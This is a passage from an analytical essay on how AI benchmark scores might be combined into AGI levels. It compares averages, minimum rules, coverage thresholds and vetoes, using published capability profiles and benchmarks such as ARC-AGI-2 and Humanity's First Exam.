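The geometric mean is 38.6 × ε^0.1, where ε is the substitute and 38.6 is the tenth root of the product of the other nine scores. Making ε a thousand times smaller halves this mean. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive, because once ε is well below 1, the result is about ten times ε and the other nine scores hardly affect it.

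Even the paper's own geometric mean for GPT-5 depends on the units of the substitute. The main text puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets the substitute at one millionth, which would give a mean of about 10. The published figure of 16 fits a substitute of 0.0001 points. This is probably because the appendix writes scores as fractions of 1, and one millionth on that scale is 0.0001 points out of 100.

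Fourati suggests thinking of the substitute for a zero as the smallest competence a test could detect. Hendrycks and colleagues' marking is much coarser than that. They award whole marks, each worth 10 points of a domain score, so the lowest possible score above zero is 10. If a zero could mean anything less than half a mark, GPT-5's geometric mean could be anywhere from 0 to 45.

The AUC varies less, but replacing the zero with 1 point still raises it from 23 to about 36. The replacement value also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is about twice GPT-4's. Its geometric mean is about 4 times GPT-4's with 1 point in place of each zero, and about 66 times with 0.0001, because GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has one.

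A small improvement in the missing ability then has an enormous effect. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that memory storage rises from 0 to 30:

| | Storage at 0 | Storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (zero replaced by 0.0001) | 15 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean (zero replaced by 0.0001) | 0 | 49 |
| AUC (zero replaced by 0.0001) | 23 | 54 |

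An opponent of compensation should want some of this, since going from no long-term memory to a poor one may well be the most useful improvement to such a system. But going from 30 to 60 would lift the geometric mean by only 4 more points. The first 30 points count for about ten times as much as the next 30, mainly because of the substitute. If the substitute were 1 point, the first 30 would add 16 to the geometric mean instead of 39.

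The number of zeros also depends on how a scheme groups its tasks. GPT-5 scores zero on 18 of the 47 parts that make up the ten domains. Only one domain has an overall score of zero, because the arithmetic mean within each of the others combines any zeros with higher scores.

Fourati also tries the geometric mean inside the domains. With the original weights, GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 and its hearing from 60 to about 1. Fourati concludes that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. That seems hasty. Under this calculation, a system that scored zero for rhythm, which is worth 1 mark in 10, and full marks for every other part of hearing would score 25 for hearing. Few people would consider a missing sense of rhythm that severe a hearing impairment.

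### Does ARC-AGI-2 confirm the stricter score?

Fourati offers outside evidence for the AUC. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, one version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another about 10%, both closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored roughly 6% according to the paper, close to its AUC of 7%.

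However, the two percentages measure different things. A score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on the difficulty of its puzzles, which its designers made hard for the models of the time. With an easier set, the same argument supports the other average. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5.1, the model after GPT-5, at 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.8% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

The puzzles also don't test long-term memory storage, and GPT-5's AUC is 23 mainly because it scores zero on it. The imagined successor with a storage score of 30 would have more than double GPT-5's AUC, but it might not solve any more puzzles.

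Later results no longer show this match. OpenAI reported 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, three times its predecessor's score, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page now lists a best result of 95%. A model with no long-term memory storage can't get an AUC above about 38, even with full marks for everything else. So either models gained much more long-term memory as they improved at these puzzles, or the puzzle scores no longer track the AUC. No published profile of a newer model shows which is true, but the agreement in late 2025 looks like a coincidence between two scores that were changing at different rates.

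The BIG-Bench comparison has a different flaw. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a page in a public collection of AI tests, shows that the 6% is a harmonic mean over 23 tasks and belongs to GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 of 2023. The arithmetic mean of the same 23 scores is 22.8%, close to GPT-4's arithmetic mean of 27 on the ten domains. So when the same kind of mean is used for both, the benchmark agrees with the ordinary average about as well as with the stricter one.

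GPT-4o scored zero on two of the tasks, so its harmonic mean needed an adjustment too. Adding 1 percentage point to every score before taking the mean reproduces the published 6.0. Inspect Evals reran the test on the same model and got 7.9, which the same adjustment reproduces.

The rerun shows that a harmonic mean can change a lot when very low scores change slightly. GPT-4o's arithmetic mean fell from 22.8% to 22.1%, but its harmonic mean rose from 6.0 to 7.9. The rise came from three tasks, whose scores went from 0 to 1%, from 0 to 0.5% and from 0.5% to 1%. Together, these gains amount to about four more correct answers in a test of 4,520 questions. They alone would have raised the harmonic mean to 8.2, but small losses on other tasks offset part of the increase.

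The benchmark's paper recommends the harmonic mean only for the full set, and the plain share of correct answers for a smaller set of 460 questions. This is prudent because the smaller set has only 20 questions per task, so a single lucky answer raises a task's score by 5 percentage points.

### A reversal between two real models

The choice of average can also change which of two models ranks higher. Fourati applies the method to four models from 2025, using 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro in areas including science, coding, vision and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro has an arithmetic mean of 71.9 and a harmonic mean of 61.0. It ranks first for every exponent in this range because it has the highest score on 16 of the benchmarks and loses only narrowly on the other, which tests coding.

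 The order of the next two does depend on the average:

| Benchmarks included | Arithmetic: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, as published | **58.2**, 56.5 | 39.7, **42.3** | 10.8, **16.8** |
| All 17, with GPT-5.1's tool-assisted score on ScreenSpot-Pro | **61.8**, 56.5 | **47.1**, 42.3 | 13.0, **16.8** |
| Without MathArena Apex | **61.8**, 59.9 | 50.0, **51.9** | 27.8, **41.5** |
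| Without MathArena Apex or ScreenSpot-Pro | **65.7**, 61.5 | **59.7**, 53.2 | **51.8**, 41.9 |

In the first row, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other two averages. The other rows show that GPT-5.1 leads on all three once two benchmarks are removed. This suggests that the first-row result reflects the choice of benchmarks, though an opponent of compensation might say that the arithmetic mean was masking GPT-5.1's weak spots.

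One of the two is ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can navigate high-resolution screenshots of professional software. In the table that Fourati used, GPT-5.1 scores 3.5 on it and Claude scores 36.2. But OpenAI reports a score of 64.2 for GPT-5.1 when the model can run Python code, and notes that scores are much lower without it. Replacing 3.5 with 64.2 gives GPT-5.1 the highest geometric mean.

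That substitution isn't entirely fair to Claude, whose score might also rise with such a tool. Still, the score of 3.5 doesn't distinguish a model that can read a screen with ordinary software from one that can't read it at all. Whether to count the tool makes a difference of less than 4 points under the arithmetic mean, but it determines the models' order under the geometric mean.

MathArena Apex has even more influence on the harmonic mean. GPT-5.1 scores 1.0 on it and Claude 1.6, and this one benchmark accounts for more than 60% of each model's sum of reciprocals. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), Apex consists of 12 problems from 2025 competitions that the leading models of the time could not solve, so scores on it are low by design. Because the harmonic mean gives low scores the most weight, the choice of the hardest benchmark in a collection nearly determines the harmonic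 ranking.

The gap between 1.0 and 1.6 is also tiny, less than a tenth of one problem. All four models' published Apex scores are consistent with 16 attempts at each problem, or 192 per model. If the testers ran it that way, GPT-5.1 succeeded twice and Claude three times. If Claude had succeeded one fewer time, its harmonic mean would have fallen from 16.8 to about 12.3, still ahead of GPT-5.1's 10.8. If GPT-5.1 had succeeded once more and its tool-assisted ScreenSpot-Pro score had been used, GPT-5.1 would have led by about 18.3 to 16.8.

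## Grading a system by its weakest ability

The minimum rule gives a system the grade of its lowest score:

level = grade( min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) )

Grading a system by its weakest ability is the strictest form of the generalised mean. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, so this rule gives it the lowest possible level, whatever its other nine scores are.

The case for such a severe rule rests on an argument about how abilities work together:

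1. Real work draws on several abilities at once.
2. When one of them is missing, the others cannot replace it.
3. So the weakest ability limits the whole system.

### How many abilities does a task need?

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it covers only "several" abilities, and the conclusion requires something closer to "all". Most of the examples Hendrycks and colleagues give of abilities working together involve two or three of their ten domains. For example, recognising an image takes vision and general knowledge, and working out what someone else believes takes reasoning and general knowledge. A system with no long-term memory storage could do either.

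The gap between "several" and "all" makes a large difference to the grade. Suppose each task uses a fixed number of the ten domains, picked at random, and GPT-5's score on a task equals its score in the weakest domain that the task uses. Its average over all possible tasks would then be:

| Domains per task | Tasks that need memory storage | GPT-5's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57 |
| 2 | 20% | 38 |
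| 3 | 30% | 28 |
| 5 | 50% | 17 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

The first row is the arithmetic mean and the last is the minimum. Even if the weakest ability a task uses limits performance on that task, the minimum is the right overall grade only when every task uses every ability. With two or three domains per task, GPT-5 scores well below its mean and well above zero. The domains a real task needs aren't random, though. A months-long project almost certainly needs long-term memory, so the last row may be closer to the truth for that kind of work.

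Burnell and colleagues state their own version of the claim more cautiously. They expect a system with a significant weakness in one faculty to be unable to do "some real-world tasks" that most people can do. The premises don't seem to support a stronger claim.

### Can another ability fill in?

The "capability contortions" mentioned earlier, the long contexts and search tools that make up for poor memory, count against the second premise. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a search tool hides two different weaknesses, the model's unreliable access to facts from its training and its lack of any updatable store of its own experience. Search helps a lot with the first but much less with the second, because a search engine can't find what a colleague told the model last Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down where the tool can look.

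The suggested remedy for the missing memory is a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. But this module would also be an add-on, and it's not obvious why it would count as an ability while a search tool counts as a contortion. It may be better to distinguish add-ons by how much of the missing ability they supply in practice.

Burnell and colleagues take the opposite view and would grade the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and that the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone also wouldn't represent what people use. But including the tools changes what some tests measure. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. They recommend at least giving the human participants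 the same tools.

A system can be strong in other abilities and still be very weak in one. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) covers 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops, with five questions of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, got 3 of the 85 questions right. Newer models have since replaced both, but in these two, good reasoning did not make up for poor visual perception.

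So the second premise holds for only some pairs of abilities, but the minimum rule assumes it holds for all of them.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 relies on the weakest ability without turning it into a formal rule. It divides cognition into ten faculties:

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and processing sensory information |
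| Generation | producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | focusing on the parts of a situation that matter |
| Learning | gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching |
| Memory | storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | planning, holding back impulses, switching approach |
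| Problem solving | finding effective solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | interpreting social situations and responding well |

The first eight are building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition each combine several of them.

Assessors first give the system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability where possible, and the tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people. They should also be held out, meaning unpublished and unavailable for training any system. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large and representative sample of adults, chosen as described earlier, does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the assessors calculate the system's percentile among these adults on each faculty, and the ten percentiles make up its profile.

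Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

| Profile | What they claim about the system |
|---|---|
| Below the sample's median on one or more faculties | It has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts |
| Above the median on all ten | It can match at least 50% of the sample and is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts |
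| At the 99th percentile on all ten | It can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of faculties |

They add a warning to the last claim. No practical sample captures the full scope of human ability, so they would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusions. (The caption to their picture of this profile describes a system above the sample's maximum on every faculty. A footnote explains that this would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.)

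The claim about the second profile is true of each faculty taken singly, but a system may beat different halves of the sample at memory and at attention. If a system scored exactly at the median on all ten faculties and the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would score below it on all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, the figure would be 1 in 11. The claim about the third profile holds up much better, because at most 1% of people beat that system on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on one or more of the ten.

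A system's weakest faculty determines whether it gets past the first profile, so the framework effectively applies the minimum rule. The framework has no overall score and doesn't define which profile would count as AGI, but Burnell and colleagues say that a system behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They leave open how much such a gap would matter in practice, because researchers haven't yet established how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

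No one could have calculated the minimum when the framework appeared. DeepMind announced a contest alongside it, with $200,000 in prizes, to build tests for the five faculties where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Assessors can average whatever faculties they have measured, but with half the list missing, they know only that the minimum is no higher than the lowest score so far.

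### What measurement error does to a minimum

Even with all ten tests in place, the minimum is easy to get wrong. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on every faculty, so that it fits the second profile. Each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, which means that about two-thirds of measured scores fall within 5 points of the true value. A single score then has an 84% chance of coming out above 50. If the ten errors are independent, the chance that all ten scores do so is

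0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

In the other 82% of cases, the profile would show a weakness that the system doesn't have. But the mean of the ten scores would be above 50 more than 99.9% of the time.

The trouble grows with the number of faculties, even though the system is equally good at all of them:

| Faculties tested | Chance that all scores exceed 50 | Lowest score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 55 |
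| 5 | 42% | 49 |
| 10 | 18% | 47 |
| 20 | 3% | 46 |
| 50 | 0.02% | 44 |

Adding a task can only lower a system's minimum score or leave it unchanged. Even with perfect measurement, a longer list of tasks may reveal a real weakness, and measurement error makes the minimum fall even when there is no weakness to find. An assessor who tests more tasks will therefore tend to award lower levels than one who tests fewer, and minimums from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

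(These figures would be less extreme if the errors tended to move together. If all ten were always too high or too low by the same amount, the chance of passing would stay at 84%.)

One might accept some unfair failures as the price of catching real weaknesses, but at this level of precision the rule doesn't catch them reliably either. Compare the even system with one that is at the 45th percentile on a single faculty and the 70th on the other nine:

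| Pass mark and standard error | Even system passes | System with one weakness passes |
|---|---|---|
| 42, error of 5 points | 95% | 73% |
| 50, error of 5 points | 18% | 16% |
| 58, error of 5 points | almost never | 0.4% |
| 50, error of 2.5 points | 79% | 2% |

With a pass mark of 50, the two systems have nearly the same chance of passing. If the mark is lowered to 42, a system passes unless the test gives fairly strong evidence of a weakness, and if it is raised to 58, a system fails unless the test more or less rules one out. Only the last row shows a clear difference between the two systems, and halving the error generally takes about four times as many questions for every faculty.

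Burnell and colleagues ask assessors to report the uncertainty around each score, which may come from poor tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, or a system that answers differently each time. This is sensible, but assessors would still have to choose where to put the burden of proof.

### Searching for any failure

A list of ten faculties, or any other fixed list, may leave out whatever a system is bad at. An open-ended form of the rule, which uses no list, was outlined by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Burnell's co-authors, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Roughly, he proposed that a system should first match people on a broad set of tests. If determined testers then can't find an ordinary cognitive task that people can do and the system can't, he would count it as an AGI for practical purposes. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI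 puzzles, described much the same test in December 2024, saying that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

This rule takes a system's lowest score across all tasks that people find easy, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. It is hard to cheat because developers can't train a system on questions that don't exist yet. A single failure is enough to fail a system, but a pass is never final, because the testers may not have thought of a task the system would fail, or may have stopped looking too early.

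If testers could draw 300 easy tasks at random and the system passed them all, they could be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such tasks. In practice, there is no complete collection of easy tasks to draw from, and testers choose questions because they suspect the system will fail them. Whether a system meets Legg's condition depends on how long testers search for failures and how good they are at finding them.

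Known failures also tend to disappear, so the search for failures has to start again with each generation of models. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with trick wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The site's owners used to report that these people beat every model, with Claude Fable closest at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out.

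### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, starting from social-media posts in which people had shared elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. Every question had to be simple and relatable, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

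Each of these questions has three close variants, making 136 families of four, or 544 questions in all. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 432 of the questions are private, and a public contest is open until December 15 for everyday questions that models still get wrong.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter count, a model earns credit for a family of questions only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four tries (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By that count, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

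Requiring consistency amounts to taking the minimum score over repeats. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the minimum of the 16 scores in a family is 1 only when every answer is right. The exam then averages these minimums over the 136 families, so a model that fails one family still gets credit for the others. Taking the minimum across families as well would give every model zero, since even the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, missed the equivalent of about ten families.

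Astra's mistakes cluster in a few families of questions. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, so if its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, which looks more like a few specific weaknesses than a general tendency to make mistakes. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. This gives some support to the second premise of the weakest-link argument, at least for visual perception.

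The choice of rule over repeats also matters for longer tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks in which an agent has to complete a chain of dependent steps using other software. Each model had five tries at each task:

| How the five tries combine | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on at least one (the maximum) | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Success on all five (the minimum) | 42.2% | 86.1% |

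The models score nearly the same on the share of tasks solved at least once, but their scores differ by up to 44 points when a task must be solved in all five attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points. DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved the highest share of tasks at least once but ranked only near the middle for consistency. Smaller models' scores fell the most between the average and the all-five count. GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 26.3 points, while those of the frontier models fell by 1.8 to 3.8.

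A minimum over repeated tries has the same weakness as a minimum over tasks, because adding more can lower the score but never raise it. A system that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets 16 answers in a row right 85% of the time and 100 in a row only 37% of the time. A consistency score therefore means little without the number of tries. Models seem to be improving when that number is held fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models repeat their successes more often on every benchmark it examined except HealthBench, which covers medical questions.

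### People have weak spots too

An obvious objection to the minimum rule is that most people would fail it. Someone who gets lost easily or can't follow a tune is still generally intelligent. The calculation for the second DeepMind profile is symmetric, so if 1 person in 11 is below the median on all ten faculties, 1 in 11 is above it on all ten. The other 10 in 11 would have what the framework calls significant cognitive weaknesses if assessors graded them as they grade machines. Hendrycks and colleagues face a similar problem, conceding that their score of 100% describes a highly proficient person with mastery in every area they test, which is more than a college degree implies.

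The same objection applies to Humanity's First Exam. Faisal reports that its human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best five models. At least three of four raters had to get each original question right, so most people can answer these questions. But Kelly and colleagues looked only for questions that people find easy and models sometimes miss. A search for the reverse would presumably make people look just as unreliable.

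One reply is that Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with a whole population rather than an individual. This reply works for measuring jaggedness, but it is a weaker defense of a minimum rule, which would still hold each system to a standard that few people in that population could meet.

Lowering the standard helps more. If the rule required only a 5th-percentile score on each of the ten faculties, about 60% of people would pass even if the faculties were unrelated, and more would pass if they were positively correlated. The rule would then screen for severe deficits, which is arguably what it should do, given the example of an amnesic system.

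As the argument stands in these sources, I think the most convincing reply is that copies of a model can't cover for each other's weaknesses. People's weak spots differ, so an office can give the map-reading to someone who reads maps well, but a thousand copies of one model all have the same gap. Different models might do better as a team, since the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* succeeded on largely different questions. But the best of them solved only 10.6%, so even with no overlap, the six together would have solved less than two-thirds of the test, on which people averaged 96%.

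## Requiring a share of tasks to reach a standard

Under the minimum rule, a system with one score of zero gets the same grade as a system with ten. A coverage rule is more forgiving, because it sets a standard for every task and lets the system miss that standard on some of them. Whoever writes the rule has to choose two numbers, a depth cut-off *d* for each task and a breadth threshold *q* for the share of tasks passed. With *n* tasks and a score *s*ᵢ on each,

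coverage(*d*) = (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ ≥ *d*) / *n*

and the system earns the level if coverage(*d*) ≥ *q*.

In GPT-5's profile, 8 of the 10 domains reach 40, 5 reach 50 and 3 reach 90. GPT-5 therefore passes a rule that requires 80% of domains to reach 40, but fails one that requires more than half to reach 50. Three domains score exactly 40, so raising the cut-off from 40 to 41 would lower the share of domains that reach it from 80% to 50%.

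### One score settles the result

If a level requires 80% of the ten domains to reach 40, the eighth-highest score alone determines whether a system passes. If that score is at least 40, so are the seven above it, and the system passes. If it is below 40, at most seven domains can have reached 40, and the system fails.

The same reasoning works for any breadth threshold *q*. With *n* tasks, the deciding score is the *m*-th highest, where *m* is *q* × *n* rounded up. This score is a percentile of the system's own profile, not the system's percentile among people. For example, requiring 80% of tasks to reach *d* means requiring the 20th percentile of the profile to reach *d*.

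| Breadth threshold | Domains that must pass | Deciding score | GPT-5's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | lowest | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | second-lowest | 30 |
| 80% | 8 | third-lowest | 40 |
| more than half | 6 | fifth-lowest | 40 |
| half | 5 | sixth-lowest | 60 |

The last column gives the highest depth cut-off that GPT-5 meets at each threshold. The top row is the minimum rule, and a majority rule is the same kind of rule using a different row. These are also the rules that Marichal's three conditions allow, so they work on ordered grades such as Emerging and Expert.

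The arithmetic mean is the average coverage over every possible depth cut-off, while a coverage rule uses only one cut-off. For example, GPT-5's coverage is 90% for cut-offs up to 30, 80% from 30 to 40, 50% from 40 to 60, 40% from 60 to 70, 30% from 70 to 90 and 20% from 90 to 100. Multiplying each coverage by the width of its range and adding the results gives 27 + 8 + 10 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 57, which is GPT-5's mean.

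That choice affects which abilities developers have a reason to improve. GPT-5 needs one more domain to pass "more than half at 50". Working memory, memory retrieval and vision are each 10 points short, and memory storage is 50 short, so a developer aiming for that level would work on one of the first three. Under the minimum rule, the same developer would work only on memory storage. A coverage rule gives no credit for improving a weak ability until it reaches the cut-off, or for improving an ability already above it.

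### What "most" means in Levels of AGI

The best-known coverage rule comes from the 2024 paper "Levels of AGI", in which Morris and colleagues award a level for a given performance on "most" cognitive tasks. The paper gives explicit performance cut-offs, at least for the levels above Emerging, but it is less clear about what share of tasks counts as "most".

They write that a system can be assumed to have a given level, for practical purposes, if it passes "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark at that level, including tasks that testers add later. They don't name a required percentage, which they call an open research question, but they expect it to be "a very high percentage" and probably not 100%, since broad but imperfect generality would still matter and individual people are inconsistent too. Yet they write that showing a system is *not* an AGI at a given level simply requires finding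 tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

Taken literally, these statements give different rules. The first is a majority rule, the second needs something like 90% or 99%, and the third is close to taking the minimum. The third resembles the open-ended test that Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, described in his 2023 interview. The authors may have meant "majority" loosely, or expected testers to keep adding hard tasks until passing most of them was impressive, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

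An invented system shows how much is at stake. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and the system's results are as follows:

| Level | Tasks at exactly this level | Tasks at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 200 | 20% |
| Expert | 350 | 55% |
| Competent | 360 | 91% |
| Emerging | 85 | 99.5% |
| below Emerging | 5 | 100% |

The system is an Expert AGI if "most" means 51% of tasks, a Competent AGI if it means 90%, and an Emerging AGI if it means 99%. If a single failure rules out a level, the system doesn't even qualify as Emerging. The ambiguity mattered little in 2023, because chatbots were still Emerging at most tasks and so fell short of Competent under any threshold above half. It matters once a system reaches a level on more than half of the tasks but not nearly all of them.

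A 99% threshold also allows no failures on a list of fewer than 100 tasks. With ten domains, for example, a system must reach the standard in all ten, which is the same as the minimum rule.

The share of people who count as "generally competent" would also differ between the three thresholds. If the cut-off is the median person on each of the ten faculties in DeepMind's framework, and every pair of faculties again has an assumed correlation of 0.5, about 45% of people would be above the median on at least six faculties, 18% on at least nine and 9% on all ten. A majority rule would therefore include nearly half of people, roughly as the 50th percentile suggests, but a 90% rule with the same cut-off would be much stricter than it sounds.

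Measurement error matters less than under the minimum rule, but how much less depends on *q*. With a cut-off of 50 and a standard error of 5 points, the evenly skilled system from the last section passed the minimum rule only 18% of the time. It passes 51% of the time if nine passes out of ten are enough, and 99% if six are enough. But when nine are required, the last section's system with one real weakness passes almost every time. The one permitted failure covers that weakness, while the even system may fail more than one task through measurement error alone.

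### The 2026 restatement as a floor

Morris and colleagues describe the levels differently in their 2026 paper on jaggedness. They write that the "floor level" of general capability determines the level of AGI progress, citing the 2024 scheme. They also compare the levels to a floor above which spikes of ability rise.

If the floor is a system's weakest score, this replaces "most" with "all". Two passages support that reading, since they refer to a floor "across all skills". But the paper's introduction defines generality as a floor that is a measurable baseline "despite lagging valleys of lower performance". The floor can have valleys below it only if it is higher than the weakest score, as it would be if it were a low percentile of the profile, such as the 10th. The 2026 wording would then match the "very high percentage" of 2024.

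The low-percentile reading seems more charitable, as the paper doesn't mention changing the rule. Still, taken literally, "floor" would put the invented system at the bottom of the scale, while "most" would make it an Expert AGI.

One reason to prefer the stricter language is that a plain coverage rule can't require a minimum level of any particular ability. The 2026 paper suggests that a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much impact, however good its mathematical reasoning. The amnesic system of Hendrycks and colleagues, with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage, has 90% coverage at every depth cut-off up to 100, so it would reach the top level under a 90% rule.

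### Mandatory tasks and vetoes

One way to close that gap is to require a system to pass every task on a shorter list, as well as a share *q* of all tasks. The 2024 paper leaves open whether its levels should have such a list, but it describes some abilities as prerequisites for generality, including learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. The argument for requiring learning is that no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, so a general system must be able to learn what it can't yet do.

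On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a 90% threshold allows 100 failures. If 40 of the tasks test learning, a system that can't learn anything could fail all 40 and still pass with up to 60 other failures. Making some faculties mandatory prevents this, but it also applies the minimum rule to those faculties, so a system can again fail through bad luck. If three of the ten faculties were mandatory, the evenly skilled system would pass all three only 60% of the time.

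Somebody also has to define the mandatory ability, learning new skills. A language model can often learn a new procedure from a few examples in its prompt, but it loses the procedure when the conversation ends. It is not obvious whether this counts as learning a new skill, and the answer would decide the level of a model like GPT-5, which scores zero for long-term memory storage.

A veto works without naming any task in advance. The idea is familiar from ELECTRE TRI, a method that the operations researchers Wei Yu and Bernard Roy developed in the early 1990s for sorting options into ordered categories. In simplified form, it places an option in a category if two things are true:

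- The criteria on which the option reaches the category's boundary carry enough of the total weight.
- On no criterion does the option fall short of the boundary by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

Suppose a level starts at 40, the required share is 80%, and a shortfall of 30 points or more triggers the veto. GPT-5 reaches 40 in the required eight domains, but its score for memory storage is 40 points short, so it doesn't get the level. If the next level down starts at 25, GPT-5 gets that one, because nine domains reach 25 and storage is only 25 points short. The amnesic system would fail every level that starts at 30 or above.

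A veto is a second coverage rule, with a breadth threshold of 100% and a much lower depth cut-off. In the example, GPT-5's third-lowest score has to be at least 40 and its lowest has to be above 10. Because the second standard is so low, ordinary measurement error rarely triggers it. An evenly skilled system at the 55th percentile would need an error of 35 points to fall to the 20th. (The full version of ELECTRE TRI also phases the veto in gradually, so that one point more or less doesn't change the result so abruptly.)

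This rule seems to handle the amnesic system better than either the minimum or a 90% rule alone, because it allows mediocre abilities but not missing ones. However, the veto threshold is another number to choose, and nobody has yet shown how low an ability can go before it seriously impairs a system's work.

### Taking the middle grade

Majority judgment, a voting rule that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007, belongs to the same family. Each voter gives every candidate a grade in words, such as Good or Poor. A candidate's overall grade is the highest one such that more than half of the voters gave the candidate that grade or better. With an even number of voters, this is the lower of the two middle grades.

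Applying the rule to an AI system means treating each task as a voter. On the four invented grades from earlier, GPT-5 gets at least a 2 in only five domains but at least a 1 in nine, so its overall grade is 1. For the raw scores, the rule takes 40 as GPT-5's middle score instead of averaging 40 and 60.

When two candidates have the same middle grade, Balinski and Laraki remove one copy of that grade from each and compare the new middle grades, repeating this until they differ. The same method would help rank AI systems within a level.

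In an election, this rule gives voters little reason to exaggerate. A voter who already grades a candidate above the middle grade can't lift the result by grading higher still. Similarly, a developer can't raise a system's level by training it harder on its strongest abilities. But the main justification for letting half of the voters overrule the rest is that each person has an equal claim to be heard, and this doesn't apply to abilities. A system that reaches the standard in six abilities out of ten may be of little use if memory is one of the other four.

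### A precedent in measuring poverty

Economists use the same pair of cut-offs to measure poverty. In a method devised by Sabina Alkire and James Foster, researchers first determine whether a person is deprived in each of several respects, such as nutrition, schooling or electricity. They then count the person as poor if the weighted share of deprivations reaches a second cut-off. The United Nations Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford have used this method since 2010 in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, where the second cut-off is one-third.

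Economists could have used a simpler rule. Calling a person poor for any deprivation, which matches the minimum rule, tends to count too many people, while requiring deprivation in everything tends to count too few. A cut-off in between avoids both problems, but somebody has to choose it. By the index's standard, GPT-5 would not be "poor" with a depth cut-off of 40, because it fails in 20% of its domains, but it would be "poor" with a cut-off of 50, because it then fails in half of them.

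Two of the index's practices would suit AI levels. First, its publishers use more than one breadth threshold. They also report people deprived in 20% to 33% of the weighted indicators as vulnerable to poverty, and those deprived in 50% or more as severely poor. An AI assessor could likewise publish the level a system would get if the required share of tasks were 51%, 90% or 99%. Second, the index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations among them, so the figure worsens when poor people become deprived in more indicators, even if the number of poor people stays the same. Publishing an AI system's coverage beside its level would show similar changes that the level alone would hide.

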